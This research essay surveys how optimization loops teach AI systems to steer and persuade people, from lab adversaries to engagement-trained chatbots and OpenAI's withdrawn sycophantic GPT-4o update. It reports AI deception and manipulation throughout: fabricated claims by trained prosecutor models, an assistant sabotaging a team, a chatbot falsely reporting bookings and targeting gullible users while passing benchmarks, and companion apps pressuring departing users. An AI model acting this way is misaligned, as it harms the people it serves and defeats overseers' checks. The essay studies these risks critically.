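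Even so, a weak simulator can be useful for choosing which messages to test on real people. If the charity tests the simulator's top 50 messages on enough people to identify the best one, that message's real advantage will average about 2.8 points. The best of 50 randomly chosen messages would average 2.2, and the charity would have to test more than 200 random messages to match 2.8. A simulator would reduce testing just as much for someone searching for a manipulative message.

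The example treats the simulator's errors as random, but a program that rewrites its messages can learn where those errors are, as the one in Meta's email experiment seems to have done. In a more extreme case, described in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. They rewarded each model almost entirely for how far it raised a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt.

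When the juror started at 10%, training one of these models raised the juror's average increase from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The model also used more coercive language, such as "I urge you to update your belief", which seems better suited to a program that reports a number than to a human juror. No people served as jurors, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain was real persuasion, but it does show that a search can produce deception that nobody requested.

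Simulators can also produce effects that people do not show, even without a search. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, people showed no clear effect, but simulations based only on demographics showed a significant positive effect and those based on surveys showed a significant negative one.

Simulations can also miss effects that occur in people. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. The twins may have learned the well-known result from their training text. They also tended to be more rational and better informed than people, so a search that relied on them could miss a trick that works on real customers.

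### Fewer participants and less review

Simulation can protect people from bad experiments. A hospital could discard alarming or misleading drafts of a leaflet before any patient reads them, and psychologists could drop the most distressing versions of a task. The protection is only partial, since a simulated patient with near-perfect knowledge may understand a leaflet that would confuse real patients.

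Peng and colleagues describe the ability to simulate harmful scenarios "without ethical risk" as part of the technology's appeal. That is reasonable for the simulation itself, but people may later receive the message it produces. A language model is generally not a human subject legally, so a search that uses only simulated participants usually needs no ethics board approval.

Digital twins are a less clear case because they imitate real people. Collecting the original answers involves human participants, but anyone who obtains the data can run searches without recruiting anybody. The public dataset behind Peng and colleagues' twins has about 15,000 downloads.

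If a university team later tests the messages that did best in simulation on real people, its ethics board may see only those few messages. Unless the board asks, it may not learn what the search was designed to maximize or which kinds of people it simulated. A company could skip the test and send the best-performing message straight to its customers.

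## Laboratory loops that learn to steer choices

Some simulated participants are accurate enough to train a program that steers real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan gave the clearest demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They call the steering program an adversary because its goal can conflict with the participant's.

People respond too slowly to provide the huge number of trials an adversary needs for training. The researchers therefore worked in three stages:

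1. **Predict.** A small neural network, the learner model, studied data from people who had done a task in its ordinary form. It learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and results.
2. **Train.** The adversary practiced on the learner model. It controlled what the simulated person saw or received, and it earned a reward when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
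3. **Test.** New participants did the task with the adversary in control.

In the closed-loop version, the learner model tracks the real person's choices during the test, and the adversary uses this record to choose what comes next. An open-loop adversary gets no information about the person, so it relies only on what it learned in simulation.

Neither version learned anything from the test participants that it could use on later ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that researchers could retrain the learner model on the new data and repeat the whole process until people behaved as desired. They conjecture that this would often succeed.

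### Two options with equal rewards

In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The researchers picked one square as the target for the adversary to steer people toward. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not favor the target by giving it more rewards.

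Researchers fitted the learner model to data from 484 people. In the test, 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The learner model had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so the bias in people was about three quarters of the simulated bias (20 versus 26.4 percentage points). General-purpose language models have matched human effects much less closely, but they are not fitted to a single task.

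The adversary worked mainly through timing. People saw only whether the square they chose paid. The adversary tended to schedule the target's rewards for when people would choose it, and the other square's rewards for when people would miss them. Someone who came to prefer the target was therefore reacting sensibly to a misleading sample of the rewards.

Steering choices this way required a good model of the person. The researchers trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard formula similar to the Rescorla–Wagner model. That adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but only 58.1% for the learner model based on people. The adversary trained on human data did about as badly against Q-learners, at 55.2%.

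### Causing mistakes and sharing money

The second task tested self-control. In each of 350 trials, people saw one of two kinds of shape. They had to press the space bar for the common kind, which appeared 90% of the time, and do nothing for the rare kind. The adversary tried to cause as many mistakes as possible by choosing when the rare shapes appeared. It could not change the number of rare shapes, and it was open-loop, so it did not react to people's performance.

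People made an average of 9.5 errors when the shapes were timed randomly. The 139 new participants who saw the adversary's timing averaged 11.7, or 23% more. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so some of the difference could be due to who took part. They also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which would hide any very large effects.

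The third task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money, worth one cent each, and could invest some with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to return. The learner model was trained on data from 232 people who had received random repayments.

The researchers trained two adversaries for this game. One maximized its own earnings, so its reward in each round was:

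reward = 3 × investment − repayment

The other tried to produce a fair outcome. It received nothing until the last round, when its reward was:

reward = −|adversary's total − participant's total|

Fairness depended on the participant as well as the adversary. Someone who invests x units and gets back r has 20 − x + r, while the adversary has 3x − r. These are equal when r = 2x − 10, so if x is 10, a repayment of 10 leaves both sides with 20. If x is less than 5, the adversary has less than the participant even if it returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore had to get people to invest enough to make an equal split possible.

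Both adversaries behaved as they were trained to. In tests with 209 people, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than a program that made random repayments. The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary, tested with 155 people, repaid more and left a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or random repayments. The two adversaries had different objectives but used the same game, learner model and training method.

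### Quantitative models against intuition

The task with two squares came from a competition. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to design the reward schedule that would most strongly bias people towards one option. They wanted to compare "choice architects", who rely on psychological principles such as the importance of first impressions, with "choice engineers", who search for the schedule that works best on a quantitative model of how people choose.

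The rules allowed about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules, far too many to test on people. Entrants could also submit an adaptive program that reacted to each person's choices. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the possible benefits by trying several designs on simulated Q-learners:

| How they designed the schedule | Target choices, fixed schedule | Target choices, adaptive program |
|---|---|---|
| Using a principle about first impressions | 55% | Not tested |
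| Using the correct model | 64% | 70% |
| Using the wrong model | 53% | 52% |

An accurate model gave engineers a clear advantage, but a wrong one was worse than a simple psychological principle.

Academic teams submitted entries, and the organizers tested them on 3,521 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule came from a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices. That schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition alone.

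Two of the competitors give a different account in *Behind RaCaS*. They based their adaptive program on a hunch that people like to feel they have understood a pattern, so it made the target's rewards easier to predict than those of the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, which they report as the best result of any entry, fixed or adaptive. Their fixed schedule, also based on intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winning fixed schedule.

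The two accounts may partly concern different tracks, with CATIE ahead among the fixed schedules and the pattern-based program among the adaptive ones. Even so, the competition does not show that models generally beat intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision making* (2025), the competitors' paper, argues that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. A search that used Q-learners as simulated people would probably have missed the competitors' technique, because Q-learners have no preference for patterns.

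The hand-designed program also did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which got 70% on essentially the same task. Automation's main advantage here was needing less insight. The competitors had to notice how their test subjects talked about the task and turn that observation into a program. Dezfouli and colleagues could apply one general method to three tasks, as long as they had data on how people behaved in each.

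### Steering without predicting the person first

A program can sometimes learn to steer a person while interacting with them. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people play a continuous game against a machine. Participants moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on where they moved or touched and on a hidden number that the machine chose. The machine had a different goal, and its success also depended on both inputs.

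The researchers ran three experiments with 20 people each. In the first, the machine adjusted its number to improve its own result, and people did better when it adjusted faster. In the second, it estimated how each person responded to it and chose its best reply, which also moved the outcome in the person's favor.

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted a rule instead of a single number. If h was the person's position, the machine's number was L × h. The machine tried two slightly different values of L, compared its own costs, and moved L in the better direction:

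new L = L − step × (cost with L + Δ − cost with L) / Δ

Here Δ is the small difference between the two values, and the step controls how far L moves. After repeated adjustments, the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, while the participants' costs had risen.

The machine needed no information about what people wanted and no earlier data on them. Its rule changed which position was best for participants, and they still chose roughly the best one available, so it was not exploiting a mistake. Better reasoning about the bar would not have protected them unless they had also worked out how the machine was adapting.

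#### Learning from recordings

A program can also learn to influence people from recordings of ordinary behavior. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. For the first experiment, they recorded pairs of people playing and trained a program on the recordings, without building a simulated player. None of the recordings showed one player deliberately and successfully influencing the other in the way the new tasks required.

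In some of the games the program learned from, a player put a plate on a counter, and in others, a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The program combined these pieces and learned to leave a plate near its partner, who would then serve the soup. In tests with ten people, it scored higher than programs that imitated human players.

In a second experiment, a version that also estimated the partner's current strategy learned to redirect people towards more valuable ingredients. When the researchers paired it with a scripted partner that could not adapt, its advantage over the other programs largely disappeared. This suggests that it came from influencing people rather than from playing better itself.

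Hong and colleagues intended the influence to help players perform better, but they call it a "double-edged sword" because a program with the wrong objective could make people perform worse. Their method also makes it easier to learn how to influence people, since companies already have extensive records of how their users behave.

### Misleading a team

An adviser can steer people by managing how much they trust it. In *Learning to Lie* (2025, later at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues tested this on 75 university students in teams of three. Each team answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing a question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. The team earned the points it had given to whoever answered correctly.

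For the first ten questions, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it tried to lower the team's score without the students' knowledge. It used a model of how trust changes to decide when a wrong answer would do the most damage, since too many wrong answers would make the students ignore it. Twelve teams had an assistant that used a model adapted from psychology, and 13 had one that used a neural network trained on teams' behavior.

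Scores fell in both groups, though the drop was statistically significant only with the neural network (p < 0.01, compared with p = 0.12 for the psychological model). Students gradually lost trust in the assistant, but only after it had done substantial harm.

The experiment had no comparison group in which the assistant gave the same number of wrong answers at random times, so some of the harm could have come from the assistant being less accurate. The neural network did significantly more harm than the psychological model, which suggests the choice of model mattered, but the two assistants may also have differed in how often they were wrong.

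Musaffar and colleagues published the details of their attack so that others could develop defenses. They argue that it would be largely ineffective in real settings, partly because it needs quick feedback on whether each answer was correct. Their argument is reasonable for this attack, but a later system might need less feedback.

### Detecting steering from behavioral logs

If steering changes people's behavior in a recognizable way, an auditor might be able to detect it from records of their choices. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, based on tasks like the first two in Dezfouli and colleagues' study. The method fits a neural network with only four internal units to people's choices. A network that small is easier to interpret than the larger ones usually used to predict behavior.

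They then look for the network's *fixed points*. If the network repeatedly receives the same input, such as "chose the first option and got no reward", its preference between the options changes a little each time, then settles. The value where it settles is a fixed point. It is also an attractor if nearby values move towards it.

George and colleagues measure preferences in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and positive and negative values favor opposite options. For the input above, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary data and +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. These can be converted into probabilities:

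1 / (1 + e^0.24) ≈ 44%  and  1 / (1 + e^−1.11) ≈ 75%

A slight preference for one option had become a strong preference for the other. George and colleagues found that in this task only the fixed points for unrewarded choices changed significantly. The adversary seems to have affected mainly how people reacted when a choice went unrewarded.

The proposed audit fits the small network to each user's log, calculates this fixed point, and flags the user if the point falls outside the normal range. The test would probably be better at detecting steering across a whole service than at proving that a particular person was steered. Suppose it flags 80% of people who have been steered and 5% of those who have not. If a service with a million users steers 1% of them, the test flags 8,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly. If the service steers everyone, the test flags 800,000 people, far more than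 the 50,000 it would flag if no one were steered.

An auditor also needs to know what normal behavior looks like. Researchers can establish this in the laboratory by collecting data with random rewards, but on a commercial app, every user's log may come from a system that was already optimizing something. The auditor would also have difficulty distinguishing harmful steering from helpful steering, such as that of an adversary trained to be fair. Anyone with access to the test could train a new adversary to avoid it.

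#### Predicting who is susceptible

George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before any steering predicts their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation between people. Separately, they classify 36% of participants as resistant and find that these people had almost no preference at baseline.

The prediction could be weaker than it looks. If susceptibility means how far the same fixed point moves, some negative correlation is automatic, because a person who starts unusually low has more room to rise. If people's fixed points before and after steering were unrelated and equally varied, the correlation between the starting point and the change would be −0.71, with a slope of −1. The reported slope is −0.86. A better test would be whether the baseline measure predicts how often each new participant chooses the adversary's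 target.

A valid measure of susceptibility would be dual-use. A gambling site could use it to identify customers who need spending limits, but also to decide whom to target. A regulator could use it to check whether a service treats susceptible customers worse than others. If the resistant 36% did not respond to steering at all, leaving them out would raise the average effect per targeted customer by 56%. Protection and targeting require the same data and calculation. George and colleagues present the ability to estimate risk before any manipulation begins as an advantage, but it would be equally useful to a manipulator.

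### How far the results carry beyond the laboratory

Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency CSIRO, called the study theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering" (CSIRO, 2021). The experiments show that a program can learn to steer people without anyone telling it how, but they are much weaker evidence that it could steer important decisions.

In the task with two squares, a choice could win or lose someone only a cent, and participants had no reason to prefer either square beforehand. People choosing a loan or a political candidate have existing opinions and more reason to think carefully. On the other hand, the adversary had to give both squares equal rewards, while a shop can offer more discounts on the product it wants to sell.

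The effects may also fade. Lebovich, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) studied people's habit of favoring one of two options even when feedback gives them no reason to, in *Stability and robustness of idiosyncratic choice bias*. *Rooted in Choice*, a post about the research, reports that feedback designed to push people towards a particular option still had an effect a day later. After a month, the effect had halved and people's original preferences were returning. This fading offers little protection when the aim is a single purchase, or when the program can steer people every day.

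In most of these experiments, the program also controlled all the feedback. Participants could learn about the squares only by choosing them, whereas a borrower can compare lenders or ask a friend. Online services have less control than the adversary did, but they often decide which posts, prices and notifications people see.

Most of the methods needed data from the same task or a similar one. This is a real obstacle for an outsider, especially since adversaries trained on the wrong model did badly, but a much smaller one for a company with years of records from its own app. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a language model for predicting individuals' decisions across psychological tasks. If such models become accurate enough, data from one setting could help someone steer people in another.

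Finally, the adversary had very few options. Before each choice between the two squares, it could assign a reward to both, to neither, or to either one, and in the trust game it could choose among five repayments. A program that persuades people through conversation can choose almost any sentence, which makes the search harder but gives it many more ways to succeed.

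## Chatbots optimized for persuasion and engagement

A chatbot chooses each message after seeing the person's last reply, so a single conversation gives a closed-loop system many chances to influence someone and many responses to learn from. Developers can reward a chatbot for good ratings (such as a thumbs-up), changes of opinion (which researchers measure by asking the same question before and after a conversation) or engagement (such as whether the person comes back the next day).

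People respond too slowly to score every sentence a chatbot might write, so developers usually train a reward model, a second model that predicts the response. Reinforcement learning uses these predictions to change the chatbot itself, as Meta did with AdLlama. A simpler method, best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes N drafts of its next message, and the program sends the one with the highest predicted reward:

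message sent = the draft m with the highest R(m, conversation so far)

Suppose R predicts how far a message will move someone towards supporting a policy. If the predictions for three drafts are 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7 points, the person sees the draft that scored 1.1. Selection also works on a commercial chatbot that the developer cannot retrain.

Most experiments on AI persuasion involve no such training. They measure how much a fixed model influences people, so they do not show how much a closed loop could increase that influence.

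### Training on changes of opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with chatbots. The study covered 19 language models and 707 issues, and later appeared in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

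The team used the early conversations to make later ones more persuasive. They trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion, and used it to choose among at least 12 drafts of each message. The table compares these methods with other ways of increasing persuasion.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect on opinions (points) |
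|---|---|
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.26 (not statistically clear) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing in initial training | 1.59 |

Extra training increased persuasion by as much as 51% in relative terms, and prompting increased it by as much as 27%. The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A group with little computing power could therefore build a highly persuasive model. The gain was smaller for commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

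Personalization helped less than many people had feared. The models received people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions their demographic details. This result may not apply to a company that has years of someone's private messages.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. They trained a small language model in stages and had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with an earlier version trained on conspiracy websites. The researchers then trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, rewarding it for preferring the one that had changed readers' opinions more. This stage added only 0.03 standard deviations.

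The difference may come from the method. Dalmiere and colleagues adjusted the model and tested single texts, while Hackenburg and colleagues selected among drafts throughout a conversation. Dalmiere's study was also smaller and could have missed a modest benefit. With about 167 people in each group, the true effect of the last stage could be anything from a loss to a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations. So the evidence that a loop can learn from real changes of opinion comes mainly from Hackenburg's UK study.

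Other researchers train chatbots on simulated people, which lets them reward every message. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses a model to play the person being persuaded. The reward after each turn is the change in the simulated person's belief, measured from the model's internal state. A real person's belief can't be measured this way, and asking about it after every message would interrupt the conversation.

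#### Opinions and actions

Rewarding a chatbot for changing people's opinions may be the wrong choice if the goal is to get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had fixed models encourage 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

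The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Of the eight instructions the team compared, the one to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. The instruction that combined the other seven raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points.

Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures was only 0.05. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Even so, a campaign that wants signatures would do better to reward its chatbot for signatures than for changed opinions, and software can record signatures more easily.

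### What happens to accuracy

Chatbots in the UK study were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model to select responses lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

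The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The false claims may have been a byproduct of making more claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A reward based on opinions would not discourage false claims, because a false claim that persuades someone is rewarded as much as a true one.

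People's own impressions would not correct it either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

### Telling a chatbot to manipulate

A chatbot may be able to manipulate people without being trained to do so. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o and rated them again.

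One version tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological strategies. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option:

| Decision | Helpful version | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

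The list of strategies made no clear difference, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. Each hidden-goal group made 114 purchase decisions, so the results are consistent with anything from an increase in harmful switches of about 11 percentage points to a decrease of about 14. Even without the list, the model was given each participant's personality traits and instructed to consider the associated vulnerabilities. The comparison therefore tests only whether the list adds anything to those instructions.

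Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison in their much larger Google DeepMind study. One version of the model was told to use specific manipulative tactics, while another was given only a covert goal and told not to deceive people. In conversations about public policy, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the first version's messages and 8.8% of the second's, but the two had similar effects on people. On other topics, the first version had more effect on some outcomes, strengthening more people's existing preferences about investments and changing more people's minds about health supplements.

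Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to measure influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which analyzes 1,035 conversations between people and AI, similarly found that existing methods of identifying manipulative tactics do not track how much people's beliefs change. Removing every message that contains a known tactic could leave much of a chatbot's influence intact.

### Training for engagement

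Companies can measure engagement without asking users anything. An early example comes from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on data from the app's users. The simplest kind predicted whether someone would reply to a message:

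R = probability that the user sends another message

Other versions used star ratings or whether the user asked the chatbot to rewrite its message. The chatbot then wrote several drafts, and the program sent the highest-scoring one.

The company tested the method on live users. In the best case, average conversations were 70% longer than with the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention, the share of people still using the app after a given number of days, rose by more than 30%. Reward models trained on more data produced longer conversations, with no sign that the increase was leveling off.

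Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they enjoy. That is often true, but people may also stay because they are lonely or find it hard to leave. The team planned to alternate between retraining the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations, which would have made the system a full closed loop.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play the user, exchange a few messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and identified six manipulative tactics. These included implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and ignoring the goodbye.

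A reward for continued conversation would favor any of these replies that kept people talking. But the replies alone do not show that such a reward produced them, because a developer might have asked for a clingy character, or the model might have imitated one from fiction.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

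OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

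The update also passed an A/B test, in which a small group of users seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between two answers and how much people use the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter and will then score better on a test that uses the same ratings. People can also approve of a chatbot that is working against them. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 87% of people who discussed purchase decisions with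 the version that had only a hidden goal described it as helpful.

OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.

### How a chatbot learns to target gullible users

A chatbot can also learn to flatter or mislead only the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users, partly because the experiment could have harmed real ones. They began with a small Llama model that had received safety training and repeated the following steps:

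1. **Talk.** The chatbot has conversations with many simulated users.
2. **Rate.** Another language model plays the users and rates the chatbot's messages.
3. **Train.** The chatbot becomes more likely to write messages like the highest-rated ones and less likely to write messages like the lowest-rated ones.

When all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In one task, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

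The researchers then made the users in a therapy-like task more varied. Only 2% were gullible, meaning they gave good ratings when the chatbot supported a harmful habit, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the gullible users' harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the gullible users from cues in their background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

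Suppose, as a simplification, that every user gives either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A chatbot that always gives sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, and one that always encourages bad habits gets a thumbs-up from 2%. A chatbot that adapts to each kind of user gets a thumbs-up from everyone, so training on this feedback favors targeting even though nobody asked for it.

#### Why average scores hide the harm

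Harmful behavior is hard to detect from averages because most conversations are fine. If 2% of users are gullible, and the chatbot behaves badly with 90% of them and with nobody else, only 1.8% of all conversations are harmful. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has about a 40% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If the same share of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had been gullible, that would have been 10 million people.

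Standard tests can miss the harmful behavior completely, because their questions may lack the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on the chatbot trained with 2% gullible users, and its scores did not differ from those of the original model.

The experiment does not show how many real people would reward such behavior. An 8-billion-parameter language model supplied most of the ratings, and the researchers chose tasks where they expected trouble. But a chatbot can learn this behavior even if only a small group of users rewards harmful replies, as long as it has some way to recognize those users. Larger models from another family also learned harmful behavior from this kind of training.

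#### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy-like task, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's benchmark scores, so it could make a harmful model look safer.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings, but training still rewarded subtler deception that the filter missed. The chatbot started discouraging people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

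Wei and colleagues, who trained models to persuade simulated jurors, had more success when they changed the reward. Their best results came from combining a penalty for misconduct with guidance on acceptable strategies and a few honest examples. Training models to recognize fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. A penalty still requires detecting the misconduct, so subtle manipulation could escape it as it escaped the filter.

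### Which studies closed the loop

None of the studies that trained on real people's responses ran a fully automatic loop. The repeated loops used simulated people, as the table shows.

| System | Source of the reward | How far the loop went | Test on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK political chatbots | Real changes of opinion | One round of training | Yes |
| Texts on US political questions | Real changes of opinion | One round of training | Yes |
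| Chai | Real users' behavior | Reward models trained on past conversations | Yes, in the app |
| GPT-4o update | Real users' ratings and other rewards | One of several updates, with staff deciding on the launch | Yes, in ChatGPT |
| Chatbot for gullible users | Simulated ratings | Many rounds | No |
| Prosecutors in simulated trials | Simulated changes of belief | Many rounds | No |

The studies of petitions, hidden goals and companion apps' goodbyes tested models without training them on the results. They show what a chatbot can already do and give a baseline for measuring what a closed loop adds.

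It is hard to predict how much more persuasive a chatbot would become after many rounds with real people. The gain of 2.3 points in the UK came from a single round, and Hackenburg and colleagues think a less restricted version of their method could produce a larger one. But later rounds might add little if there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded.

### How large and lasting the effects are

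Some measured effects are small. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after talking to them for about six minutes. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, personalized texts written by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

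Chatbots can be more persuasive than skilled people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments on 6,923 people, AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage seems to have come from how much information AI could provide. When limited to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that chatbots had a larger effect than people did, 0.203 points compared with 0.135 on its scale. But the human message was a video of a minute or less, while the chatbots had a full conversation, so the format could explain the difference.

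Most of AI's persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 UK study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. AI had also raised donations from a £1 bonus more than professional fundraisers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

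Some of this influence is beneficial. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories, and others in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt them. They also suggest that conversations full of facts could leave people better informed if the facts are accurate. In the 2025 study, instructing a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so developers might be able to require accuracy without losing much persuasiveness. Wei and colleagues found it harder to balance the two, but their simulated juror may have been easier to deceive than a person.

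The experiments also paid people to take part. Few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes, the median length of the 2026 conversations, debating public policy with a chatbot. This is a serious obstacle for a political campaign that has to find an audience, but a much smaller one for a companion app that people already open every day.

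## Ethics review of research on people

University researchers normally need an ethics board's approval to run experiments like these, and they need it before they recruit anyone. In the United States, most boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule, published in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*. A board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Unless a study qualifies for a faster procedure, a majority of the board must meet to discuss it, and a majority of those present must approve it.

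### What a board checks

The purpose of a study matters because the board has to weigh the risks to participants against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. Researchers must keep the risks as low as a sound design allows. The main risk in an experiment on coin flips may be boredom, but an experiment that tries to change how people manage their debts could do much more harm.

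The board then checks what participants will be told before they consent. It can waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver, so some field experiments run without participants' knowledge. Recruitment must be fair, with extra safeguards for people vulnerable to pressure, such as children, prisoners and people in poverty. These rules mainly concern who enters a study, so a closed-loop experiment could start with a fairly recruited sample and then be used to find which messages work best on its most vulnerable members.

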